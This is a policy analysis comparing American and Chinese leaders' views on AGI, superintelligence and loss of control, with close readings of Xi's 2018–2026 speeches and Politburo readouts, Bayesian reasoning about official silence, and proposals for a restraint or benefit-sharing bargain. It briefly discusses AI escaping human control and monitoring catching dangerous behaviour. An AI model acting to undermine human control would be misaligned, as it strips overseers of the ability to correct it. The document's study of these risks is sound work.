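# What American and Chinese leaders believe about transformative AI, and whether the difference blocks a bargain

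## What is being compared, and why does it matter for a bargain?

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and both governments call it decisive for national power. They have differed over whether human-level or superhuman AI is near, whether the first country to build it would dominate the others, and whether people could keep it under control. If the most powerful AI is as dangerous or as valuable as some experts expect, both countries might gain from an agreement to hold it back or share it. These differences matter because both governments would have to think the subject worth negotiating. Their positions have also changed quickly, so any claim about what either government believes needs a date. During 2026, Xi Jinping spoke publicly of keeping AI under human control, while Donald Trump took up the term "super intelligence" and opposed robust regulation.

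### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term for the foundation Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He meant it to be more inclusive than rival terms, because it describes the size of the effect and leaves open what kind of machine produces it. The definition sets a high bar, and Muehlhauser found in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered it misunderstood it. When Trump calls AI "bigger than the internet", it is hard to tell whether he means something on the scale of the industrial revolution or just a very large new industry.

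Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says it may be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. It adds that the expected dates have since moved much earlier, with many experts now expecting AGI within a decade and a few holding that it has already arrived. David Edelman, a former White House official, said on a Brookings Institution podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), that nobody will get "some big memo" on the day AGI arrives.

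Two terms are ambiguous. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or AI that is general-purpose rather than built for one task. The Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI in general since September 2026, so an American official who talks about SI may be referring to a customer-service chatbot.

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it similarly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, this would require AI that is able to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while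 others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Politicians can therefore find experts to cite whether they fear the risk or doubt it.

### Four beliefs that need not go together

People often ask whether a government "believes in AGI", as if that were one belief. It is at least four:

- Timing: such AI is near.
- Advantage: the first state to have it gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its terms on all others.
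- Danger: it could cause a catastrophe, whether through loss of control, misuse or war.
- Salience: it deserves a large share of the leader's attention now.

Unlike the rest, salience concerns how an issue ranks against other issues. Suppose two heads of government both expect AGI within six years, and both believe that the winner would dominate and that AGI might escape control. One of them discusses it every week with her closest advisers. The other is dealing with a banking crisis, a border dispute and a succession fight, and last spent an hour on AGI in the spring. Although they agree on timing, advantage and danger, only the first is likely to send a senior envoy to talk about it.

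A leader who believes that transformative AI is coming soon and would give the country ahead a lasting advantage, but who dismisses the danger, has strong reason to race. One who accepts the timing and the danger but doubts that a lead would last has much less reason to. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) divides the belief about advantage into three claims that a rival of the United States might doubt: that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that Washington would use it to threaten another country's survival. Patell and Guest are far from sure that such an advantage is possible, because the leading state would have to reduce the harm it could expect from nuclear retaliation to a level it could bear.

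Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how Washington policy circles took up several of these ideas together after the release of ChatGPT: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever got there first would hold lasting dominance. Even the definition of AGI often includes a strategic advantage. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, writing in *The Wire China*, describe the most common formulation as AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, "thereby" creating crucial strategic advantages for whoever reaches it first. Under that definition, a Chinese official who expects human-level AI but thinks rivals would soon copy it would seem not to believe in AGI. It is safer to leave the advantage out of the definition and ask about it separately.

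### Who counts as a leader

In China the Communist Party outranks the government at every level. Xi leads the Party as General Secretary, with the Politburo below him. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), the Politburo had 23 members in March 2026, seven of whom formed its Standing Committee, the country's top decision-making body. Premier Li Qiang, the Party's second-ranking official, heads the State Council, the cabinet that administers what the Party has decided. Central commissions and leading groups handle much of the work between decision and administration. Xi typically chairs these groups but does not always manage them closely, according to the Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics*.

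These bodies present a single position in public because they settle their disagreements before they publish. Wang (2025) describes the process in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*. Officials argue in an internal channel that the public does not see. Once the leaders agree, they fix the result in a set phrase, a *tifa*, and release it through official media, and lower officials show loyalty by repeating it word for word. The political report to a Party Congress takes about a year to draft and draws several thousand suggested revisions. Small changes in wording can matter. In 2013 the Party announced a shift in economic policy by replacing the "fundamental role" of markets in allocating resources with a "decisive role". In *Ghostwriters of Reform*, Zhao likewise describes official writers as working impersonally, in someone else's name, while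 the institution answers for the text.

So when a Chinese minister repeats the Party's line on AI, an observer learns that the minister is loyal and that the line still holds, but little about the minister's own view. If Politburo members disagree about AGI, the disagreement will mostly be missing from public texts, though Wang thinks analysts can sometimes infer a dispute when an official fails to repeat a phrase or responds with a different one.

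American leaders hide less, but their statements are harder to combine into a single view. The president sets policy for the executive branch, but cabinet secretaries give their own speeches, members of Congress answer to their own voters, and commissions set up by Congress publish advice that Congress is free to ignore. The Brookings podcast from June 2026 opened with clips of three officials from the same administration. Trump said the country was leading China "by a lot". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to keep a lead over China, which he described as "trailing substantially", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". The claims of a comfortable lead are a little at odds with talk of an arms race, and none of the clips mentions AGI. In 2024, an advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, had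 urged Congress to fund a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. That recommendation is good evidence of the commissioners' views but weak evidence of any president's.

Company executives further complicate the American side. They hold no office, but Beijing may interpret their forecasts about AI as statements of American intent. Patell and Guest quote research on AlphaGo, the Go-playing system built by Google's DeepMind. The research found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power.

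### Inferring belief from public evidence

Outsiders cannot observe what Xi or Trump thinks about AGI, so they infer it from speeches, documents, budgets, appointments and readouts, the official summaries of closed meetings. For China, they pay special attention to the Politburo's collective study sessions, where an outside expert lectures the members on one subject and Xi then speaks. According to the Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026), the sessions serve to gather expert views, refine the leaders' thinking and align the Party's posture. CSIS, a Washington research institute, adds that the choice of subject can signal what the leadership considers important. A session on AI is therefore some evidence that the leadership considers AI important, even when the published speech is bland. Word counts are weaker evidence. Wang criticises analysts who draw political conclusions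 from how often a term occurs in one speech, because a phrase's importance depends on who approved it and which document it appears in.

Most of this evidence consists of statements that a government could easily make whatever it believed. Any government will say that AI is strategic and must be safe. A costly signal is an action that a government would avoid if it did not hold the belief the action suggests. The idea comes from the study of threats and promises. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a slightly different definition suited to that field, in which a costly signal is a statement or action that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it fails to follow through. CSET sorts these signals by when the sender bears the burden. A government can make a public pledge that would be embarrassing to break, or spend money at the start on facilities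 for testing AI. It can accept a continuing burden, such as accounting for the chips in its data centres. It can also spend money up front on something that may later earn it back, such as AI models whose workings are easier to interpret.

Even a signal that requires sacrifice can be ambiguous, because one action can fit several beliefs. Trump says that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", yet his administration has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues infer from this that the government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. That is a fair reading, but a president who expected AGI might allow the sales anyway, for the revenue or to keep Chinese firms dependent on American hardware. Signals can also become less reliable over time. Patell and Guest point out that a promise that binds a state today may not bind that state once AI has made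 it far stronger, and that its leaders or their aims may have changed by then.

Silence is the hardest evidence to weigh, and a small calculation helps. Imagine an observer who thinks it 50 per cent likely that a group of leaders believes AGI is near. The leaders hold a meeting on AI, and the readout omits AGI. Suppose that leaders with the belief would omit it 80 per cent of the time anyway, because their drafters stick to approved phrases or because they prefer not to alert a rival. Suppose that leaders without the belief would omit it 95 per cent of the time. (Both figures are invented.) Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

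P(belief, given omission) = (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46

The observer should lower the estimate only slightly, from 50 per cent to 46. If the readout had mentioned AGI, the same assumptions would give 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80 per cent. A mention is far more informative than an omission here because it is rare from both believers and non-believers, but four times as likely from believers.

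How much an observer can infer from silence depends on how often leaders who believe in AGI would leave it out. If they would omit it only 20 per cent of the time, one silent readout should lower the observer's estimate that they believe to 17 per cent. Anyone who infers disbelief from Chinese silence therefore needs to show that believing leaders would have spoken. Further examples add little. Ten silent readouts would lower the estimate to about 15 per cent if each were an independent observation, but if a single decision about wording governs all ten, they may be no better evidence than one. A costly signal, like a mention of AGI, is evidence of belief because leaders without the belief would rarely send it.

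### The bargain

The bargain is an agreement between the United States and China about the most powerful AI, made before either has a decisive lead. One version is mutual restraint, in which both states hold off from building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes this, and predicts that every party will want assurance that the others are running no secret projects. In the other version, the two states share the gains from AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that each state could promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins. They reason that a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power is worth more to a state than a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Under a more concrete design from the Institute for Law & AI, a joint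 laboratory would produce one base model with an American and a Chinese version, and the two countries would split the computing power for running them about equally. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) explains why sharing has to be agreed early: some deals benefit both parties only while neither knows how things will turn out, and a state that has already won has little reason to give anything away.

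A leader who thinks AGI is decades off has little reason to make concessions to guard against it, and so may not bother to negotiate. A leader who thinks it is near but never acts on that belief may behave the same way. Something like this may have happened in Geneva in 2024, at the first official talks on AI. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy officials who wanted export controls lifted. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that the two sides expected different conversations. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. This disbelief would lead them to underrate the danger of losing control of it, but would also make them less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it.

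## What have China's top leaders said about AI?

Xi Jinping has spoken about AI at length only a few times. Before July 2026 his fullest remarks came at closed Politburo study sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries, notes Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, published by DigiChina, which translates Chinese technology policy and collects specialists' comments on it. Between 2018 and 2026 Xi's language about risk became stronger and more specific, while his economic aims barely changed. The published accounts of his main remarks on AI never mention AGI or superintelligence, although the Politburo used the ambiguous term *tongyong rengong zhineng* at a meeting in April 2023.

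### The 2018 session

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018, a little over a year after the government published a national plan for "new generation" AI. Gao Wen, a Peking University professer who sat on the plan's advisory committee, gave the lecture. According to the state news agency's report, translated in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for 'Healthy Development' of AI* (2018), Xi called AI a strategic technology with a "lead goose" effect, which seems to mean that other industries follow its lead. He said AI was changing international politics as well as the economy, and that developing it faster would help China gain the initiative in global technological competition. He also wanted China to control the core technologies.

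Xi was already treating AI as a source of national advantage in 2018, but an ordinary one, like the advantage a government might expect from semiconductors or jet engines. Nothing in the report suggests that the first country to reach some level of AI would dominate the rest.

Most of the report is about using AI in schools, hospitals, housing, transport, elder care, smart cities and policing. Xi discussed risk in one sentence, in the middle of a long passage on public services. He asked officials to analyse and prevent "potential risks", to protect national security and the people's interests, and to keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable". He didn't name any specific risk, and then asked for research on legal, ethical and social questions.

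The report names Gao but doesn't include what he told the Politburo. A lecture to a different audience that autumn gives some idea of what senior officials were hearing. Tan Tieniu, a computer-vision researcher and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, spoke to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. This body is much less powerful than the Politburo's own Standing Committee. Tan told the legislators that AI had made breakthroughs on single tasks such as Go and face recognition, but that general AI was "still in its starting phase" (Tan 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). He called the move from specialised to general AI an inevitable trend, and all-round human-level machine intelligence the field's ultimate goal. He also warned that researchers' unrealistic goals had caused several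 of AI's past slumps.

Tan then listed some popular misconceptions, including that AI was about to surpass people completely and that robots would rule the world within 30 years and enslave humans. He described an "angel camp" that expects a fourth industrial revolution and a "devil camp" that thinks AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and he called AI a double-edged sword. He listed "loss of control over security", loss of privacy and loss of moral standards among the social problems it might bring.

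On the four beliefs, Tan accepted that general AI would come, denied that it was near, and treated a machine takeover as an error that scientists had a duty to correct. Many Western researchers would have said the same in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Through the lecture, senior Chinese officials had also heard an eminent scientist call AI a "double-edged sword" and use a phrase for loss of control by the end of 2018. The language was therefore already familiar to them when Xi used similar words in 2026, and the new development was that the General Secretary was using it.

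### From the Third Plenum to the session of April 2025

In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's full Central Committee, adopted a long decision on reform that included a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, quote the clause in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*. Plenum decisions are among the Party's most authoritative documents, so even a short clause in one matters. This clause tells officials to set up oversight but doesn't specify which risks it should cover.

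Translation also makes Xi's statements harder to interpret, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". DigiChina warns that the right English word depends on context. In 2018 its translators wrote that Xi wanted AI to be "secure, reliable, and controllable". In 2025 CSET's translator wrote of AI's "safety, reliability, and controllability". The official English version of Xi's July 2026 speech has "safe, secure and controllable". The Chinese was 安全、可靠、可控 each time. Someone reading only the English might think that Xi had moved from worrying about national security to worrying about AI safety, when he had repeated a stock phrase.

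The Politburo returned to AI on 25 April 2025, after six and a half years in which ChatGPT appeared and the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) contains the full readout. Its headline was an instruction to officials to "persist in being self-reliant" and to be "strongly oriented toward applications". Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture. Xi wanted China to master high-end chips and basic software, and to build a full set of AI hardware and software that it controls itself. He listed China's strengths as plentiful data, an unmatched range of industries, many places to use AI and a very large market. All of these help a country spread AI through its economy, but they are less obviously the strengths it would list if it were trying to build AGI first.

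Xi then said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" along with unprecedented opportunities. He called for faster work on laws, policies and ethical rules, and for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The readout ends with a section on international cooperation and help for the Global South, which describes AI as an "international public good".

Specialists read this text differently. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how closely it matched earlier Party messages, even though the technology had changed so much. She found no mention of generative AI, large language models, reasoning models, agents, AGI or superintelligence. She also thought the choice of lecturer was telling, because Zheng is an "old-school" machine-learning researcher who works on computer vision and pattern recognition rather than the areas that were booming. Toner acknowledged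 that the readout offered only a brief glimpse, and that Chinese regulators were clearly aware of generative AI.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment was more impressed by the risk paragraph. He called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date, and took the specific measures as a sign that regulation was imminent. Wagner and Zhou took a middle position. They agreed that Chinese leaders had never before called AI's risks "unprecedented", and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual in a document at this level. But they traced monitoring and emergency response to ethics guidelines from 2021 and to a revision of the national emergency plan two months before the session. They thought the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's position.

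Wagner and Zhou's reading is the most convincing. They thought it plausible, but unconfirmed, that the session had discussed the risks of the most advanced systems. Toner and Singer are both right about what Xi said, but Singer goes beyond Xi's words when he says that the leadership recognises substantial risks "from powerful AI models". Xi didn't specify a kind of model or describe how things might go wrong. "Unprecedented risks" could mean AI that escapes control, or equally mass unemployment or a flood of political content that the censors miss. Toner's point about the lecturer is suggestive, though the Party may have picked Zheng as much for his seniority as for his field.

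Three other contributors to the same forum inferred China's views on AGI from the text, though it does not mention AGI. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought China believed it could win its competition with the United States by adopting AI widely, and did not see that competition as a race to an "elusive" AGI. Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute found policymakers "tacitly supportive" of AGI, as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thought Chinese leaders were increasingly worried that the United States meant to race to AGI and use it to gain a decisive advantage over China. He read the passage on chips as a response to that threat.

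The readout fits all three readings, so it doesn't show which is right. Triolo's reading matters most for a bargain. A leader who doubts that AGI is coming may still fear a rival who believes in it, because the rival's belief leads to chip controls and military spending whether or not AGI arrives. If Triolo is right, Beijing could have a reason to negotiate over AGI even if it doesn't expect AGI to be built.

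### January 2026: the readout and the speech

On 30 January 2026 the Politburo held a study session on "future industries", with a lecture by Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. The readout, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, contains almost nothing about danger. Xi asked officials to find scientific and effective ways to regulate, and to "guard against related risks" (防范相关风险).

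In June the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, printed the speech itself. Where the readout has only "related risks", Xi (2026), in *前瞻布局和发展未来产业*, called for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, the same three as in April 2025. He then told officials to look ahead and respond to new kinds of risk such as technology going out of control, the breakdown of ethical norms and the misuse of data (前瞻应对技术失控、伦理失范、数据滥用等新型风险). The word for going out of control, 失控 (*shikong*), is also the usual Chinese for "loss of control". This passage is evidently the warning Arcesati has in mind when she writes that Xi had "already sounded the alarm" in January.

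It is less clear which technology Xi expected to go out of control. The speech covers six fields: quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines) and sixth-generation mobile networks. Only embodied intelligence is plainly a kind of AI, and the ordinary Chinese term for AI, 人工智能, does not appear in the published speech. An engineered microbe that spreads outside the factory would count as 技术失控 (technology going out of control) as much as a robot that its operator can no longer control. Arcesati likewise describes the January remarks as being about future technologies "writ large".

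The Party probably wasn't trying to hide Xi's alarm from the public for four months, because the readout also left out other parts of his remarks. In the fuller version, which Sinocism translated as Xi's *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026), he admitted that China had "no shortage of shortcomings and weak spots". He demanded "extraordinary measures" against the technological chokepoints that hold China back, and told local governments to stop wasting money on fashionable projects. The readout omits all of this, along with the list of six fields. In the Chinese text he also told officials that leaders who did not follow new technology were like the blind men feeling an elephant, but the readout has only a mild request that they study more.

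The drafters removed nearly everything specific, whatever its subject. So the missing words are good evidence that a readout can leave out something Xi said, but poor evidence that the leadership wanted to keep its worries quiet.

### July 2026: two speeches

Xi gave two public speeches touching on AI within ten days of each other in July 2026. He gave the first in Beijing on 8 July, at a national science and technology conference, according to Xinhua's *Xi's speech at national sci-tech conference published* (2026). Most of it was about research funding, young scientists and turning discoveries into products. But in the last of his six points, he said that developers were improving and applying AI and other frontier technologies ever faster, and that the "double-edged sword" effect (双刃剑) of these technologies was increasingly apparent (Xi, *在国家科学技术奖励大会、两院院士大会、中国科协第十一次全国代表大会上的讲话*, 2026). He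 asked for ethical standards in AI and the life sciences, and again for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

The consultancy Trivium China saw this as an escalation, writing in *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) that Xi's tone had moved from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". That reading is based on the phrase "increasingly apparent", and it is fair, since in 2018 Xi had spoken only of potential risks. Still, calling AI a double-edged sword also acknowledges its benefits, and Tan had told the legislators that every high technology is a double-edged sword.

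The official summary of this speech is even less detailed than January's readout. The version carried by the financial news outlet Yicai, *习近平出席国家科学技术奖励大会两院院士大会中国科协第十一次全国代表大会并发表重要讲话* (2026), leaves out the sentence about the sword and does not mention AI. It replaces the request for ethical standards in AI and the life sciences with one for standards in "key fields". Secrecy can't explain these changes, because Xinhua released the full text the same day.

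The second speech, on 17 July, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Xi had never before addressed in person. In his *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi recalled seventy years of AI research, then said that the steam engine, electricity and the internet had each reshaped how people work and live. His list is as ambiguous as Trump's "bigger than the internet", because a technology on the scale of the steam engine would be transformative, but one on the scale of the internet might not be.

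He then asked the audience four questions. The first was "How to get along with thinking machines?" In the slightly more striking Chinese version, he asked how people should get along with machines when machines begin to think. This rhetorical question is the closest he came in any of these speeches to raising the prospect of human-level AI, and he didn't say when it might arrive.

Risk was the second of his four main points. He said AI "should be a trusted tool for humanity". Governments should take its "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) seriously, and should build up laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). This was his strongest public statement on human control, but the same paragraph ends with a call to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which sounds like a complaint about American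 export controls.

The word 失控 (loss of control) itself comes near the end, where the official English has Xi promising to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the Chinese original, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), Xi says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures that guard against loss of control (防范失控的措施越要及时完善). The translators kept the "staggering speed" of AI in the sentence before, but dropped the link between that speed and how promptly the measures must improve. The Chinese therefore suggests somewhat more strongly that the danger grows with the technology, though Xi did not say how far off he thought the danger was.

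The summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), is again weaker. It keeps the passage on inherent and secondary risks and the phrase "always under human control", but omits the sentence on forestalling loss of control and the phrase "trusted tool".

### What the missing words say about April 2025

Outsiders can now compare an official summary with the full text in three cases, and in each one the drafters cut a pointed phrase about risk. CSET has translated only a summary of what Xi said in April 2025. That summary doesn't mention loss of control, but Xi may have mentioned it in his full remarks.

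A common rule for small samples, due to the mathematician Laplace, adds one to the number of hits and two to the number of trials. Three omissions in three cases give 4/5, so the chance that a summary would drop such a phrase is about 80 per cent. Suppose an observer thought it 50 per cent likely that Xi had warned of loss of control in the room in April 2025. If he did not, the summary was certain to be silent about it. Then:

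P(warning, given silence) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44

The silence lowers the estimate only slightly, from 50 per cent to 44. The omission rate used here comes from just three cases, which weren't picked at random, because analysts notice a comparison when something is missing. The true rate might be lower, which would make the silence stronger evidence. But even an omission rate of 50 per cent would lower the estimate only to 33.

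None of Xi's three complete speeches from 2026 mentions AGI, superintelligence or large language models, though two of them dealt directly with AI. The drafters of official summaries therefore don't appear to be the ones removing AGI, and Toner's observation holds for Xi's full speeches as well as for the summaries. Xi may still discuss AGI in the Party's internal channel, or editors may have cut it from the speeches before publication, but either claim would need other evidence.

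### Does 失控 mean what AI researchers mean by loss of control?

Arcesati regards the Shanghai speech as Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, and thinks he probably meant AI systems misbehaving. But she doubts that China's leaders share the worry about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Her main reason is that the Party has talked about "controllable" AI (可控) for years and meant several things by it. It can mean that the Party controls what the AI produces, that hackers cannot break in, or that no foreign supplier can cut China off. A system could be controllable in all of these ways and still deceive its users.

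Her other reason is an essay that the Party's top theory journal published the day before the speech. She thought it used human control in a wider sense, to mean preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. A society could lose control in that sense without any machine disobeying, if people handed over more and more decisions. Western debates about loss of control concentrate instead on superintelligence and human extinction.

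Arcesati cites Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks as evidence on the other side. An inherent risk comes from the technology itself, which might include flaws in a model's design, while a secondary risk follows from AI's effects. If Xi had in mind only criminal misuse or job losses, he would not have needed the first category. Arcesati takes the distinction as one cue that he may be worried about AI behaving unpredictably, and two adjectives probably can't support a stronger conclusion.

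Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks the placement of the passage mattered as much as its wording. Chinese leaders used to mention safety last or only as a formality, but Xi put inherent and secondary risks near the top, a few days after saying more than usual about safety to the scientists in Beijing. Lu calls this a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" and attributes it to China's progress. While Chinese models lagged behind, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought it enough to regulate what companies did with them. As the models approached the frontier, Beijing had more reason to show that it understood other countries' concerns. The company Moonshot AI timed the announcement of its powerful Kimi K3 model to coincide with the conference, which fits Lu's explanation but doesn't prove Xi's motives.

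Lu's observation about placement holds only in part. When Xi spoke to Chinese officials and scientists, he raised risk last, in the fifth of five points in January and the sixth of six on 8 July. He moved it up, to second of four, only in Shanghai, where foreign heads of government and the UN Secretary-General were listening. This fits the part of Lu's account that concerns China's standing abroad, but gives less support to the idea that safety has risen among Xi's domestic priorities. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and whether anything will follow from it.

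Xi's support for open-source AI also suggests that he does not strongly fear losing control of the technology. In the same speech he urged countries to "encourage open source". Developers cannot take back a model once they have released it for anyone to download, so a leader who expected humans to lose control of AI soon would have reason to hesitate. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China says China sees an opportunity, because its open models are popular around the world and could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She still expects tighter rules at home, including more testing of models before release. Xi may well think that today's models are safe enough to share but that future ones will be dangerous, and nothing in the speech rules that out. But a government trying to persuade a rival that it was frightened of AI would not encourage open release.

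DigiChina's contributors wrote within days of the speech. According to Arcesati, it would help settle the question to see whether China speeds up technical research on safety or only tightens its control over the industry. The evidence so far shows only that, by July 2026, Xi had publicly accepted that people could lose control of AI and that governments should prepare for it. He had not said how or when people might lose control, or connected the risk to AI that surpasses people.

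### How much attention the subject gets

The topics of the Politburo's study sessions roughly indicate how much attention China's top leaders give AI. People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局集体学习* lists 24 sessions of the current Politburo between October 2022 and April 2026. Only the one in April 2025 was devoted to AI. A few others covered related subjects, such as basic research, the governance of online content and future industries. The rest dealt with employment, world trade rules, religion, the history of China's borderlands, disaster relief and, often, Party discipline.

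Most subjects get only one Politburo study session, so AI's one in 24 is not evidence of neglect. Defence is an exception. The Politburo studied military governance in July 2023 and border, coastal and air defence in July 2024. On 30 July 2026, less than two weeks after the Shanghai speech, it held another session on the armed forces, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026).

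The Politburo also met that day to discuss the economy. Xinhua's *CPC leadership sets out economic priorities for H2 of 2026* (2026) mentions AI in the same sentence as infrastructure networks and basic research. The leaders wanted officials to press on with AI Plus, the policy of spreading AI through the economy, and to "improve the governance system for artificial intelligence". The article covers domestic demand and fiscal and monetary policy at greater length, and doesn't mention loss of control over AI.

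Xi's language about human control is also missing from Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). It reports a meeting on 13 October 2026 between Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, and a group of foreign business leaders and scholars chaired by Tim Cook. Ding, who had attended Xi's keynote in Shanghai, called AI a key force in a new industrial revolution and invited his guests to support the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had just founded in that city. He hoped it would promote "shared prosperity" and safeguard "common security", both phrases from the keynote. Either Ding or Xinhua's editors may have chosen to leave out the phrases about human control.

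## Is Beijing trying to build artificial general intelligence?

Xi's published speeches don't mention AGI, but Chinese cities, ministries and state laboratories have used the term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) for years, and several of China's leading companies say they are building AGI. Western analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from this record, partly because they mean different things by "trying". A government can pay for research on human-level AI as a long-term project that may not work, as it does with fusion power, without racing to build it. In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, staged a debate on the question between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". It counted people as "AGI-pilled" only if they expected AI to surpass humans in nearly every kind of thinking within years rather than decades, and thought this justified very large investments.

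China's government certainly pays for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The evidence that it is racing to build AGI is much weaker, although some facts that sceptics relied on in February 2026 had changed by the end of the year.

### What 通用人工智能 means

In late April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo told officials in a meeting readout to attach importance to developing 通用人工智能, create an "innovation ecosystem" and guard against risks. The readout does not make clear whether the term meant artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI. Heide noted in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, a post for the research group GovAI, that no previous Politburo readout had promoted 通用人工智能.

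A couple of months later *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, carried an article explaining the term. The writer contrasted specialised AI (专用人工智能), which uses one set of algorithms for one kind of task, with general AI, which could take in and combine text, images and speech and apply what it had learned to a new task. In *Does China care about AGI?*, a February essay in his newsletter *High Capacity*, Kyle Chan (2026) takes this as a sign that the Politburo meant something closer to general-purpose AI, and ChinaTalk's Skeptic agrees. But the passage Chan quotes also supports the other side, because the writer calls general AI "strong AI" (强人工智能), an older name for AI that matches the human mind, and says it can generalise as people do and solve problems creatively.

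If the phrase means "general-purpose AI", the Politburo had noticed ChatGPT and wanted Chinese companies to build large models too. If it means AGI, China's top leaders had named human-level AI as something to develop, but even that would show only that they thought it possible and worth pursuing. The sentence gives no date and doesn't suggest that the first country to succeed would dominate the others.

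Later usage favours the general-purpose reading, at least in the part of the bureaucracy that deals with industry. China Electronics News (2024) wrote that the AI industry had already entered a stage of 通用人工智能 "represented by large models" (以大模型为代表). If the term meant human-level AI, the newspaper would have been claiming in June 2024 that human-level AI already existed. CCID (2025), a state research institute, surveyed the 通用人工智能 industry and gave figures for the large language model market. ChinaTalk's Skeptic adds that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made 通用人工智能 a focus of one funding round, alongside the metaverse. The projects it described called for data centres with 1,024 AI chips, about one per cent of the 100,000 in the largest American clusters of the time.

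Other people use the same six characters for AGI in the full sense. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, defines 通用人工智能 as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities. Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo in 2018, wrote in *People's Daily* in February 2025 that AI was passing from "weak" to "strong", and called it a strategic commanding height in competition between great powers. A translator has to judge the meaning from context each time. For April 2023 the general-purpose meaning is more likely, but ChinaTalk's Believer reasonably argues that the Politburo could hardly have discussed the subject that spring without human-level AI coming up.

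### The case that Beijing is not racing

National policy documents rarely mention AGI. Chan finds it once in the State Council's 2017 plan for new-generation AI, in a phrase about research on "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories", and finds no direct reference to it in the AI Plus initiative of August 2025. In that initiative, the State Council instead set adoption targets for new smart devices and agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks for their users. It wants adoption to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet both targets without any AI becoming as capable as a person.

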